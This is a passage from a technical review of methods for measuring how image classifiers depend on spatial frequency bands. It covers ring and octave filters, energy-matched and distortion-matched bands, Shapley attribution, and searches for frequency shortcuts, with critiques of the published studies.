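For a square image, only the Euclidean distance gives waves of equal fineness the same value in every direction. The $L_1$ distance places diagonal stripes up to half an octave too high, and the $L_\infty$ distance places them up to half an octave too low. A study that uses $L_1$ can therefore place a diagonal wave a full octave higher than one that uses $L_\infty$. In a rectangular image, $u$ and $v$ must first be converted to cycles per pixel, because ten cycles along the long side are coarser than ten cycles along the short side.

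All three distances are in use. Wang and colleagues split the spectrum by Euclidean distance. Abello and colleagues preferred $L_1$ because they considered it better suited to a discrete grid, but this is a weak reason, since the grid does not change how fine the stripes are. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) keeps the frequencies either inside or outside a square around the zero frequency.

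Yin and colleagues also used squares, but their high-pass filter keeps a square centred on the highest frequency, at the corner of the spectrum. "High frequency" in their paper therefore covers only waves that are fine both horizontally and vertically, a narrower meaning than in the other papers. The filter removes even the finest vertical stripes, which alternate from one pixel to the next.

Circular rings leave the corners of a square spectrum uncovered. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about a fifth of the coefficients lie more than 112 cycles from the centre, and the most distant are at 158. These coefficients all represent roughly diagonal waves. An experimenter can extend the last ring to include them or treat them as a separate band. Otherwise, the test never removes the finest diagonal detail.

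### Mean brightness and the direction of stripes

The zero frequency needs separate treatment because its amplitude is so large. In an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, it accounts for $0.45^2/(0.45^2+0.25^2)$, or 76%, of the total squared amplitude. If it were included when dividing that total into equal shares, it would fill most of the bands by itself. Abello and colleagues, Huber and Damer, and Kitessa and Zhao all exclude it.

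As a result, removing any of the rings doesn't test whether the classifier uses the average colour of an image. A network that labels greenish images "frog" may keep doing so whichever ring is removed. Replacing each channel's mean with its average over the dataset would test this separately without turning the image black.

A ring also combines stripes in every direction. If a classifier recognises ships partly by the horizontal line of the water, removing a whole ring deletes that line along with vertical and diagonal detail of the same fineness. Dividing each ring into wedges would separate the directions. Field's model of the visual system divides the spectrum this way, into patches that each span the same number of octaves and the same range of angles.

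Splitting each of six octaves into four directional wedges makes 24 bands, which require 25 forward passes per image instead of seven. Wedges also leave very little in the lowest bands. The four waves between 1 and 2 cycles have vertical, horizontal and two kinds of diagonal stripes, so each wedge would contain only one wave.

### How resizing changes a band

Shrinking an image leaves its coarse structure at the same number of cycles per image but at more cycles per pixel. A pattern that repeats 20 times across the image has a frequency of 0.09 cycles per pixel when the image is 224 pixels wide and 0.31 when it is 64 pixels wide. Cycles per image is the better unit for tracking a pattern across image sizes, but cycles per pixel is closer to what the first layer of a convolutional network responds to, because its filters cover a fixed number of pixels.

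Resizing also changes which frequencies an image contains. Enlarging a small image by interpolation adds no real detail, but a photograph taken at higher resolution contains frequencies absent from the smaller version, as *CSFlow* (2026) points out. Reducing a photograph from 224 to 32 pixels keeps only the frequencies up to 16 cycles per image, which is fairly low in the range of the larger image. On a $1/f^2$ spectrum, these hold 59% of the power that the larger image has between 1 and 112 cycles. Şirin and colleagues found that networks trained on texture images depended more on the lowest frequencies as resolution fell.

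A resizing step inside a model can easily go unnoticed. When used as a classifier, the image-generation model Imagen made errors more like people's than other classifiers did, and earlier researchers suspected that this was because of its generative training. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes the high frequencies.

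Shrinking another model's images to the same size and enlarging them again raised its error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.35, above Imagen's 0.31. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images more often than expected by chance. Resizing alone, without generative training, could therefore account for Imagen's advantage.

The same step would distort a comparison of importance profiles. Removing the band from 40 to 60 cycles per image cannot affect a model that first shrinks its input to 64 pixels, because at most 32 cycles per image remain after shrinking. The band's measured importance would therefore be zero regardless of what the model learned.

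Comparisons with human vision need another unit, cycles per degree of visual angle, which depends on the viewing distance. In the experiments that Wolff and colleagues used, the images covered 3 degrees, so 12 cycles per image corresponded to 4 cycles per degree.

### Rings of equal energy

Earlier work had picked thresholds by eye, as Jo and Bengio did when they looked for a radius that left objects recognisable. To avoid relying on the researcher's judgement, Abello and colleagues set the edges so that each ring-shaped band held the same share of what they called energy, averaged over all the images in the test set. They reasoned that energy was related to the amount of information in a band.

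They used ten rings for images 160 pixels wide and five for images 32 pixels wide, whose spectra have too few frequencies to divide fairly into ten. On each of four datasets, they trained networks from three convolutional families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and measured the drop in accuracy for each ring.

| Dataset | Task | Width in pixels | Rings | Where removal cost the most accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
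| CIFAR-10 | Ten classes of objects | 32 | 5 | Third and fourth rings |
| SVHN | House-number digits | 32 | 5 | Second and third rings |
| Restricted ImageNet | Nine groups of animals | 160 | 10 | Lower rings |
| VGGFace2 | Identities of faces | 160 | 10 | Lower rings, in some cases the second slightly more than the first |

The profile varied greatly between datasets. The architecture mainly affected its height and barely changed its shape, and network depth made little difference in a separate comparison on VGGFace2. A test of whether normalising each image mattered was inconclusive. Abello and colleagues therefore suspected that the data, more than the model, determined which frequencies mattered.

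They also divided each drop in accuracy by the mean squared error that the filter introduced, which is the average squared difference between the original and filtered pixels. A high ratio means accuracy fell a lot relative to the size of the change in the image. On all four datasets the ratio was higher in the middle and upper rings. In the small images this was because those rings caused the largest drops. In the large images the drops got smaller as frequency increased, but the error shrank much faster.

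Abello and colleagues found no clear-cut evidence for or against a bias towards high frequencies and suggested "mid-frequency" as a better name for what they saw. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, reached a compatible result on CIFAR-10 by keeping only the frequencies outside a circle. An ordinary network classified 43% of the images correctly from the frequencies beyond a radius of 10, and 27% from those beyond 12. Beyond a radius of 16, where only the corners of the spectrum remain, it classified 10.5% correctly, about the same as guessing.

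The difference between small and large images also appears in a test that adds perturbations instead of removing frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that networks for CIFAR-10 were vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, while networks for Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, were vulnerable mainly to low-frequency ones.

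### Equal energy is not equal distortion

Parseval's theorem links the squared amplitudes of the waves to the squared values of the pixels. With the transform as defined earlier,

$$\sum_{m,n}\lvert x[m,n]\rvert^2=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{p,q}\lvert X[p,q]\rvert^2.$$

Applying the theorem to the image that the filter subtracts when it removes band $b$ gives the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_b=\frac{1}{(MN)^2}\sum_{(p,q)\in b}\lvert X[p,q]\rvert^2.$$

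Removing rings with equal sums of squared amplitudes therefore distorts an image equally. But Abello and colleagues define the energy of a frequency as the amplitude of its coefficient, not the squared amplitude, so removing rings of equal energy can distort an image by different amounts. For example, two coefficients with an amplitude of 10 and twenty with an amplitude of 1 both add up to 20, but their squares add up to 200 and 20, so removing the two larger coefficients causes ten times the mean squared error.

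On a $1/f^2$ spectrum, the amplitude of a wave falls as $1/f$, while the number of waves in a thin ring grows as $f$. These effects cancel, so every ring of the same width has the same total amplitude. The equal-energy rings are therefore roughly equal in width, at least until they reach the edges of the spectrum, and they favour low frequencies just as equal-width rings do.

Five such rings, if circular and spanning 1 to 16 cycles as in a 32-pixel image, would hold about 50%, 20%, 13%, 9% and 7% of the squared amplitude, from lowest to highest frequency. With ten rings spanning 1 to 80 cycles, as in a 160-pixel image, the lowest would hold about 50% and the highest 2.4%, so removing the lowest would cause 21 times the mean squared error of removing the highest. The diamond-shaped rings in the paper have somewhat different edges, but its results agree with the calculation. On the larger images,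 the measured error fell steeply with frequency, whereas rings of equal squared amplitude would have given nearly the same error throughout.

The calculation also weakens the contrast between small and large images. A 32-pixel image has no frequencies above 16 cycles along either axis, and in a 160-pixel image the two lowest of the ten rings would reach about 17. The "high" frequencies that mattered on CIFAR-10 and the "low" ones that mattered on Restricted ImageNet may therefore cover much the same range in cycles per image. The datasets differ in other ways, so this explains at most part of the contrast.

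The ratio of accuracy loss to mean squared error is also biased, because weak bands get a high ratio even when the classifier is no more sensitive to them than to other bands. If a classifier's scores respond in proportion to a small change in the image, halving that change halves the effect on the scores but divides the squared error by four. The ratio therefore doubles with no change in the classifier's sensitivity.

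Dividing by the root-mean-square error (the square root of the mean squared error) avoids this and can reverse the ranking. Suppose removing the lowest ring lowers accuracy by 42 points and removing the highest lowers it by 4, and the mean squared errors are 21 and 1 in relative units. Dividing by mean squared error gives 2 for the lowest ring and 4 for the highest, while dividing by its square root gives 9.2 and 4. Part of the "mid-frequency" pattern on the larger images may come from the choice of divisor.

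### Filters matched for distortion

Abello and colleagues suggested that future work divide the spectrum into bands whose removal causes equal distortion. Another way to match distortion is to keep the bands as they are and weaken each by a different amount. If a filter multiplies all the waves in a band by $g$, a number between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is $(1-g)^2$ times the error from deleting the band.

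In the example with four equal-width bands, the highest band is the weakest, with 6.1% of the power. To cause the same error as deleting that band, the filter would multiply the lowest band by 0.71, the second by 0.36 and the third by 0.16. The lowest band would keep all of its waves and most of its contrast.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used this kind of filter in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). They first measured each model's contrast sensitivity, the inverse of the faintest contrast at which an observer detects a pattern. They showed the models images of random noise limited to one range of frequencies, varied the contrast in 160 steps, and asked whether a pattern was present. The threshold was the contrast at which a model answered "yes" half the time. They repeated the questions in 25 wordings and averaged the results.

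They measured eight openly available models this way and reported the filtering test for two of them, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B. The test used Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They adjusted the filter's strength so that filtering each frequency band gave the same root-mean-square error, repeated this at several levels of distortion, and compared accuracy with and without the filter.

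Both models lost the most accuracy when the filter suppressed the frequencies to which they were most sensitive in the noise test. The more sensitive model also lost more accuracy. The paper plots the drops as curves and compares their shapes by eye, so the size of the effect is harder to judge than the frequencies where it occurs.

The agreement is informative because the two measurements have little in common. One measures whether a model can detect faint noise, and the other measures whether it can still recognise a church or a parachute. A model could in principle detect a frequency well without using it for classification. But the evidence comes from two models of the same family, which the researchers picked because their sensitivity peaked at intermediate frequencies. The wording of the question also affected the sensitivity measurements, considerably so in some models.

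The calibration has a further problem because Hernández-Cámara and colleagues matched the reduction in variance and assumed that the errors would then be equal. This holds when the filter deletes each band completely or when the bands have equal power. Otherwise the errors can differ, because multiplying a band by $g$ removes $1-g^2$ of its variance but causes only $(1-g)^2$ of the squared error that deleting it would cause. If one band has twice the power of another, deleting the weaker band and multiplying the stronger by 0.71 reduce the variance equally, but the root-mean-square error in the stronger band is only about 41% as large. Calibrating the error directly would avoid this problem in a repeat of the test.

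### Raw drops or matched drops

Whether to use the raw drop or the matched one depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Suppose a classifier's margin is the sum of two bands' strengths, each multiplied by a weight. The low band has a strength of 10 and a weight of 1, and the high band has a strength of 1 and a weight of 3. Deleting the low band lowers the margin by 10, and deleting the high band lowers it by 3. But weakening each band by 1 lowers the margin by 1 for the low band and 3 for the high band.

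The classifier gets most of its evidence from the low band but is more sensitive to changes in the high band. Reliance is about the evidence the classifier draws from the images it is given, so the raw drop measures it better. The matched drop measures sensitivity per unit of distortion, which matters more to someone studying noise or deliberate attacks. Using it to measure reliance would understate the role of the low band because that band is strong in photographs, even though its strength may be why the classifier uses it.

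Matching the bands controls for the size of the change, which matters because deleting half of an image's power could disrupt a classifier whatever that half contained. If the low band still causes the largest drop in performance when the distortion is equal, size alone cannot explain the raw result. If it doesn't, the raw result is still compatible with reliance on the low band, because weakening a band leaves its pattern in the image, and the classifier may be able to use that pattern as well as before.

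Pixel error is also an imperfect measure of disruption. At equal error, noise added to the Imagenette images was more noticeable than missing frequencies, and it lowered the models' accuracy more. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues say the noise was more noticeable because it was unrelated to the picture.

Subramanian and colleagues matched distortion differently, by adding noise. They limited the noise to bands one octave wide, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, and tested the same noise strengths in every band. They then estimated each band's threshold, the noise strength that brought accuracy down to 50%. To keep strong noise from pushing pixels past black or white, they first reduced the images to 20% of their original contrast. An experimenter can keep adding noise until the classifier fails, whereas a filter can do no more once it has removed the band. But noise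 can also disrupt a classifier that doesn't use image detail in that band, so the threshold measures sensitivity to noise there more directly than reliance on the band.

The choice between raw and matched drops matters much less with octave bands. On a $1/f^2$ spectrum, deleting any octave causes the same error, so the raw drop is already matched. With a steeper exponent of 2.4, the lowest of six octaves holds about four times the power of the highest, and deleting it causes twice the root-mean-square error. On the same spectrum, the lowest of the four equal-width bands holds about 40 times the power of the highest, and deleting it causes over six times the error. If an experimenter deletes octaves completely and reports the error beside each drop, readers get a measure of reliance and can see how far unequal distortion could account for it.

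## Bands that act together: redundancy, Shapley values and searches over sets of frequencies

Even when the bands are matched for distortion, each test removes only one band, so the result depends on what information the remaining bands can supply.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 when bands A and B are both present, and almost 0 when both are missing. If the bands are redundant, either one alone is enough for 0.8, so removing only A or only B causes no drop. If the bands are complementary, the classifier needs both, so removing either one lowers the probability to almost 0. The two drops then add up to about 1.6, twice the drop from removing both bands together.

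| | Redundant | Independent | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both bands | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score with one band alone | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Drop after removing one band | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each band | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Independent bands each add 0.4 to the score whether or not the other is present. The drop after removing a band matches its share of the score only when the bands are independent. Redundancy is probably common in photographs because a sharp edge is a sum of coarse and fine waves, so an outline visible in one band is often visible in the next.

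### Dividing the score among the bands

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. To apply it to frequency bands, start with an image that has none of them and put them back one at a time in random order. A band's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that band returns, taken over all possible orders:

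$$\phi_b=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{b\}}\frac{|S|!\,(B-|S|-1)!}{B!}\,\big[u(S\cup\{b\})-u(S)\big].$$

As before, $u(S)$ is the score with only the bands in $S$ present, and $D$ is the set of all $B$ bands. The fraction is the probability that exactly the bands in $S$ return before $b$.

If two bands are redundant, restoring the first raises the score by 0.8 and restoring the second adds nothing. If they are complementary, the score rises by 0.8 only once both are restored. Each band comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.4 in both cases.

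*Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2024) lists four conditions, and only Shapley values satisfy all four. The bands' values add up to the total score. Bands that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and a band that never changes the score gets zero. If the score is the sum of two scores, each band's value is the sum of its values for those two scores.

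These conditions make the division fair, but they don't reveal how the bands work together. With two bands, the Shapley value is the average of the drop after removing a band and the gain from retaining it alone. The difference between that drop and that gain is the interaction:

$$I_{AB}=u(\{A,B\})-u(\{A\})-u(\{B\})+u(\varnothing).$$

It is negative for redundant bands and positive for complementary ones, and the average cancels it out.

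The Shapley value is more useful with three or more bands. Suppose a classifier scores 0.8 if it has the low band together with either the middle or the high band, and 0 otherwise.

| Band | Drop after removal | Gain from retention alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

The middle and high bands each score zero under both removal and retention, although the classifier fails when both are missing. Their Shapley values show that they contribute, but not that each can replace the other. Removing them together shows this redundancy, because the joint drop is 0.8 while the single drops add up to 0. In general, a joint drop larger than the sum of the single drops indicates that the bands are redundant, and a smaller one indicates that they are complementary.

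Removing bands in pairs can miss redundancy among three bands. If any one of the three is enough, removing two of them changes nothing, but retaining each band alone shows that it is sufficient. Removal, retention and pairwise effects are therefore best reported together. For ten bands, exact Shapley values take 1,024 forward passes per image, while these three measurements take 67: one for the original, one with every band removed, ten for removal, ten for retention and 45 for the pairs.

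The interaction also depends on the score used to measure it. Suppose two bands each add 3 to a classifier's margin, and the rest of the image contributes −1. The margin is 5 with both bands, 2 with one and −1 with neither. The contributions add up, so the interaction in the margin is zero. But either band alone keeps the margin positive, so the bands look redundant when the score is agreement with the original prediction. If the rest of the image contributes −4 instead, the margins are 2, −1 and −4. Removing either band now changes the prediction, so the bands look complementary under the same score. To learn how the classifier combines evidence, an experimenter should measure interactions in the margin or the logits as well.

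Shapley values also depend on how the experimenter divides the spectrum. If A and B are redundant and the experimenter splits A into two halves that are each still sufficient, each of the three bands receives a value of 0.27. A's total rises from 0.4 to 0.53 and B's value falls from 0.4 to 0.27, although neither the classifier nor the images have changed.

### Shapley values for 25 bins and for eight

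The number of combinations doubles with each added band, so 25 bands have more than 33 million. In *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (2020), de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues estimated the Shapley values for 25 bands from 10,000 random samples. They divided the frequency components of 224-pixel-wide photographs into these bands, replaced the absent bands with those of other images, and scored each combination by the classifier's probability for the image's class. Averaged over a dataset, the Shapley values add up to the mean probability of the true class minus the mean probability when images and labels are paired at random.

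One comparison on Restricted ImageNet used two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The adversarially trained network relied mainly on low frequencies, while the ordinary one was also sensitive to higher ones. When a picture of a primate was altered with such a change, the ordinary network labelled it an insect, and the Shapley values attributed this mistake to the high frequencies.

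Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, but de Mijolla and colleagues calculated the CIFAR-10 profiles differently, by estimating a Shapley value for each wave and then adding up the values in each ring. The total can differ from the value found by treating the ring as one band, for the same reason that splitting band A changed its credit.

Luo and colleagues kept the number of bands small enough to test every combination. Their method, I-ASIDE, divides the spectrum into eight square rings, which have $2^8=256$ combinations. With 200 images, that makes 51,200 forward passes per model. The score is the average logarithm of the probability $q$ that the model gives to the true class $y_i$, compared with the average when all bands are missing:

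$$u(S)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log q\big(y_i\mid x_i^{S}\big)-\log q\big(y_i\mid x_i^{\varnothing}\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_i^{S}$ is image $i$ with only the bands in $S$. The score is the negative of the usual loss, so a few confident mistakes can strongly affect the average, especially with only 200 images. Luo and colleagues chose 200 because their estimates changed little as they added more images.

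They also prove that, apart from a constant, $u(S)$ equals the information about the label in the filtered images minus a penalty for how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones. A band can therefore score low because it contains little information or because the model predicts poorly on the filtered images. Their description does not exclude the zero frequency, so the lowest band probably includes the mean brightness, which may account for some of its importance.

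Networks trained on ImageNet had uneven profiles, while networks with random parameters had flat ones. The flat profiles show that the method doesn't produce a apparent preference where training has created none. But an untrained network's output is almost unrelated to the label, so there is hardly any score to divide among the bands. The control therefore doesn't show that a trained network relying equally on every band would also have a flat profile.

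The same problem affects an experiment with incorrect labels. Luo and colleagues trained three networks on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, after replacing 20% to 100% of the labels with random ones. The profiles became flatter as the share of random labels grew, which they interpret as a shift towards less robust, higher frequencies. But these networks also learned less about the true labels, and that alone could flatten the profiles.

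To compare models, they subtract the smallest Shapley value from all eight and rescale the results to add up to 1. This always sets the least important band's value to zero and can magnify small differences. They then reduce the profile to a single robustness score by giving the lowest band a weight of 1 and each higher band 0.75 times the weight of the one below it. They give higher bands less weight on the reasoning that many kinds of noise are about equally strong at all frequencies, and so overwhelm the weak high frequencies of a photograph first.

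This score correlated with the models' performance on corrupted images and under adversarial attack. The vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information among them, generally scored higher than the convolutional networks, although EfficientNet, also convolutional, had comparable scores. The number of parameters didn't predict the score.

Luo and colleagues chose the factor of 0.75 because it gave the best correlation with robustness, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. A fair test would apply the same factor to models that were not used to choose it. The formula also takes the absolute difference from a flat profile, so a model that used only the highest band would still score more than half as much as one that used only the lowest.

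Luo and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. Frequency is only one aspect of robustness, since carefully designed changes to low frequencies can also fool a network. The profile is also coarse, because each added band doubles the computation. Eight bands may be enough to compare models, but they can't isolate a particular pattern of stripes.

### Ranking individual frequencies

Computing Shapley values for individual frequencies can take years for a single dataset, according to *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Researchers have therefore looked for faster ways to find a frequency shortcut, a small set of frequencies that is enough for a classifier to recognise a class.

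Shunxin Wang and colleagues used the 2023 ranking described earlier, which removes one frequency at a time, and called a class's top-ranked frequencies its dominant frequency map. The results of an earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers depended heavily on the order in which it removed frequencies. Testing each frequency with all the others present avoids this dependence but can overlook redundant frequencies.

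Before analysing photographs, they trained networks on synthetic images, where the difference between classes was known. They divided the spectrum of 32 by 32 pixel images into four bands and built four datasets, each with a different distinctive band $b$.

| Class | Frequencies in its images |
|---|---|
| 0 | The three bands other than $b$, plus a fixed pattern of eight diagonal waves |
| 1 | The three bands other than $b$ |
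| 2 | All four bands |
| 3 | Only band $b$ |

A ResNet-18 learned to recognise class 3 first in all four datasets, even when $b$ was the highest band. The network started with whatever separated a class most clearly from the others, so it had no fixed tendency to learn low frequencies first.

The researchers then deleted two bands from the test images. Recognition of class 2 changed by one percentage point when $b$ was the lowest or highest band, but fell by 9 and 18 points when $b$ was one of the two middle bands. They took the small changes as evidence of shortcuts, because the network still recognised the class without half of its frequencies. But the two remaining bands always included $b$, which distinguishes class 2 from class 1, and another band, which distinguishes it from class 3. A network that sensibly combined the evidence from both bands could therefore do well without a shortcut.

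When $b$ was the highest band, recognition of class 1 fell by 47 points, and the classifier assigned most of the newly misclassified images to class 2. Averaging over the classes would have hidden this. The paper gives dominant frequency maps only for photographs, so the experiments on synthetic images didn't test whether the ranking itself finds the right frequencies.

With photographs, false positives make the maps hard to interpret. The false positive rate for a class is the share of images from other classes that the network assigns to it. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained partly on images with altered textures, keeping different numbers of frequencies from its map for oxen.

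| Frequencies kept | Oxen recognised | Other images labelled "ox" |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 74% | 40% |
| Top 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Top 10% | 94% | 39% |

Each set contains all the frequencies of the smaller ones, yet recognition fell almost to zero at 5% and then rose again. The two rates rose and fell together, so much of the change was probably in how likely the network was to label any filtered image an ox. In a more extreme case, another network recognised 94% of container ships from 1% of the frequencies, but also labelled 64% of the other images as container ships.

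The ResNet-18's maps also worked on a vision transformer trained on the same ten classes. Given images filtered with these maps, the transformer recognised 82% of Siamese cats and 92% of container ships, with false positive rates of 22% and 25% respectively. The researchers concluded that shortcuts come from the data and can transfer between networks. The result also means that a map can work well for a network without describing anything specific to that network.

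### Searching for sets in stages

The 2025 method of Shunxin Wang and colleagues evaluates whole sets of frequencies. For ImageNet photographs, the search has these steps:

1. Divide the spectrum into a grid of 16 large patches, each 56 by 56 coefficients, along with overlapping patches that cross the edges of the grid.
2. Create 500 masks, each retaining a random 60% of the patches.
3. Filter a sample of training images with every mask and record the network's loss for each class.
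4. For each class, keep the masks with the lowest loss.
5. Divide the retained parts into smaller patches, keep a random 60% of those, and test the new masks.
6. Repeat until the patches are 2 by 2 coefficients, then choose the best mask for each class.

The search has six stages, so the final sets contain about $0.6^6$, or 5%, of the spectrum. Each filtered set of images gives the losses for all 1,000 classes at once, which helps cut the search for a ResNet-18 to 220 hours on one graphics card, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for ranking individual frequencies.

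The paper doesn't mention keeping the masks symmetric. A random patch could therefore keep only one of a wave's two coefficients, leaving the wave at half its amplitude. If so, 5% of the coefficients could affect nearly 10% of the waves.

For the ten-class ResNet-18, the search found sufficient sets that the ranking had missed. Both methods kept about 5% of the spectrum.

| Class | Recognised with the ranked set | Recognised with the searched set |
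|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 8% | 88% |
| Ox | 2% | 90% |
| Frog | 14% | 78% |
| Container ship | 54% | 76% |
| Siamese cat | 80% | 98% |
| Zebra | 80% | 70% |
| Wagon | 0% | 0% |

The average over all ten classes rose from 29% to 63%. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to testing frequencies together, which should help if many of them are redundant or complementary. But the search selects masks by their loss on images of one class, so it also favours any mask that makes the network classify every picture as "ox". The 2025 paper classifies shortcuts by recognition alone, without limiting false positives, so some of the improvement may come from such masks.

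On the full ImageNet, Wang and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, a vision transformer (ViT-b) and CCT, a transformer that begins with convolutional layers. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes each model recognised in more than half of the images, using the sets of frequencies found at different stages of the search.

| Model | 5% of the spectrum | 8% | 13% | 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
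| ResNet-18 | 22 | 111 | 381 | 642 |
| ResNet-50 | 33 | 174 | 457 | 782 |
| ViT-b | 54 | 225 | 633 | 820 |
| CCT | 142 | 442 | 755 | 890 |

All four models recognised some classes from very few frequencies, but for most classes 5% of the frequencies was far too little. Photographs that keep 22% of them look much like the originals apart from some artefacts, so recognising them is hardly evidence of a shortcut.

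CCT and ResNet-50 are about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (80.6% and 80.1%), but CCT is more accurate on corrupted ones (57.7% against 48.9%). Wang and colleagues suggest that learning such frequency sets can help a model cope with corruption, as long as it also learns other features. The causation could also run the other way, because a model that copes well with corrupted images would recognise more filtered images, and the search would then report more shortcuts for it.

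### Learning the set by gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, can also adjust a mask while the network stays fixed. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, gave every Fourier coefficient its own weight and minimised

$$\sum_x e^{[L(x_M)-L(x)]^2}+\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1,$$

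where $L(x)$ is the loss on the original image and $L(x_M)$ the loss after multiplying its Fourier coefficients by the mask $M$. The first term keeps the loss close to its original value. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it does so.

The experiments used a VGG11, an older convolutional network, and greyscale photographs from five ImageNet classes. With one mask for the whole validation set, an adversarially trained network gave more weight to low frequencies than an ordinary network, but the change differed by direction, which a profile made only of rings would have missed. Training on images of varying scale also shifted the mask towards low frequencies, while training on rotated images shifted it towards high ones.

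Karantzas and colleagues then learned a separate mask for each correctly classified image. Very few frequencies had weights above zero. Filtering with these masks preserved the network's performance but made the images unrecognisable to people. Removing the selected frequencies instead left the images recognisable to people, but the network's performance fell by about 45%. Few of the other studies test both keeping and removing the frequencies they find.

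A mask for one image has thousands of adjustable weights, so the mask itself may push the network towards a class. Karantzas and colleagues report two results compatible with this. A simple linear classifier could separate the classes using only the masks, and applying an image's mask to an adversarially altered copy restored the correct prediction. The researchers interpret the first result as evidence that each class depends on its own frequencies. Applying each mask to images of other classes would test whether it also causes false positives.

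Fast Fourier Correlation, the method of Liu and colleagues, ranks frequencies without learning a mask. It keeps the network fixed and uses gradient descent to alter the image until the loss is low. It then scores each frequency by how strongly the altered image correlates with the original at that frequency. The idea is that the altered image preserves the frequencies the network relies on. But gradient descent also preserves frequencies that have no effect on the loss, so the ranking needs a separate check.

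Liu and colleagues tested their frequency scores by deleting frequencies in order of score. On ImageNet, keeping 4% of the frequencies preserved 80% of a vision transformer's predictions. In *Fourier Feature Attribution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it took 8% to get the same result with a different score. A ResNet-50 kept 70% of its predictions with 10% of the frequencies.

Four per cent of an image's frequencies can hold far more than 4% of its power. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the lowest 4% reach about 25 cycles per image, and on a $1/f^2$ spectrum they hold 68% of the power between 1 and 112 cycles. Selecting the strongest frequencies in each photograph would capture even more. A useful comparison is therefore to keep the same number of frequencies, chosen by strength alone. The 2025 paper includes such a comparison, and the frequencies chosen by its own score generally did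 better, so strength doesn't explain the whole result.

### Whether the classifier normally uses the set

A search for the smallest sufficient set returns both bands if they are complementary, but only one if they are redundant. Which one it returns may depend on chance or on a small difference in loss, and the explanation omits the other band even if the classifier uses it just as much.

Shunxin Wang and colleagues found signs of redundancy when they ran their hierarchical search five times on CIFAR-10. For aeroplanes, the searches selected different frequencies that produced similar stripes running in different directions. Several sets of frequencies could therefore serve the same purpose, and no single run identified the only ones the network used.

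A classifier can also recognise a class from one set of frequencies and still use others. At the strictest threshold, CCT recognised over 90% of the filtered images in a few classes but did better on the complete images, so the rest of the spectrum still helped. ResNet-18 did better on filtered images of window screens, recognising 94% of them but only 66% of the complete images. Wang and colleagues concluded that it relied mainly on the selected frequencies and had failed to learn other features of the class. But keeping only a few frequencies can leave a pattern of regular lines, which may make any photograph look like a window screen. The false positive rate on filtered images of other classes would help to decide between these explanations.

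Removing the selected set from complete images tests whether the classifier needs it. A large drop in accuracy, as in the experiment by Karantzas and colleagues, shows that the remaining frequencies can't fully replace the set. The control should be removing another set of the same size and similar power, since removing any strong set of frequencies may disrupt the classifier. If the drop is small, the classifier may still use the set when it is present, and repeating the search on the remaining frequencies could find the substitute.

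New images that lack the suspected feature also provide evidence, but it can be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the ten-class networks on drawings, paintings and other depictions of related objects, including horses in place of zebras. The ordinary ResNet-18 labelled only 3% of the horses "zebra", while across all ten classes it gave the corresponding label to an average of 37% of the images. They took this to mean that the network recognised zebras by their stripes and had not learned their shape. Yet the network trained on altered textures labelled none of the horses "zebra", even though it showed little sign of the shortcut, recognising only 6% of real zebras from the top 5% of frequencies. A classifier that used both shape and stripes might also reject the horses.

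In a broader comparison, the 2025 study found that classes with frequency shortcuts did better than other classes on new photographs and corrupted images, which largely preserve texture, but worse on cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions. The pattern held in three runs of the search for each of the four models. This supports the view that the models rely on the selected features in ordinary photographs, though classes with distinctive textures may be harder for any classifier to recognise in drawings. Comparing a model that has the shortcut with one that doesn't, on the same classes, would separate the effect of the shortcut from the difficulty of the class.

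## From a frequency band to an image feature

People usually want to know which image feature a classifier uses, such as fur, the outline of a ship or a trace of image compression. Removing frequency bands shows which frequencies the classifier needs, but that alone is rarely enough to identify the feature.

One difficulty is that an edge spans many bands. The brightness of an awning with sharp light and dark stripes is a square wave, which is a sum of smooth waves:

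$$s(t)=\frac{4}{\pi}\Big(\sin t+\tfrac13\sin 3t+\tfrac15\sin 5t+\dots\Big).$$

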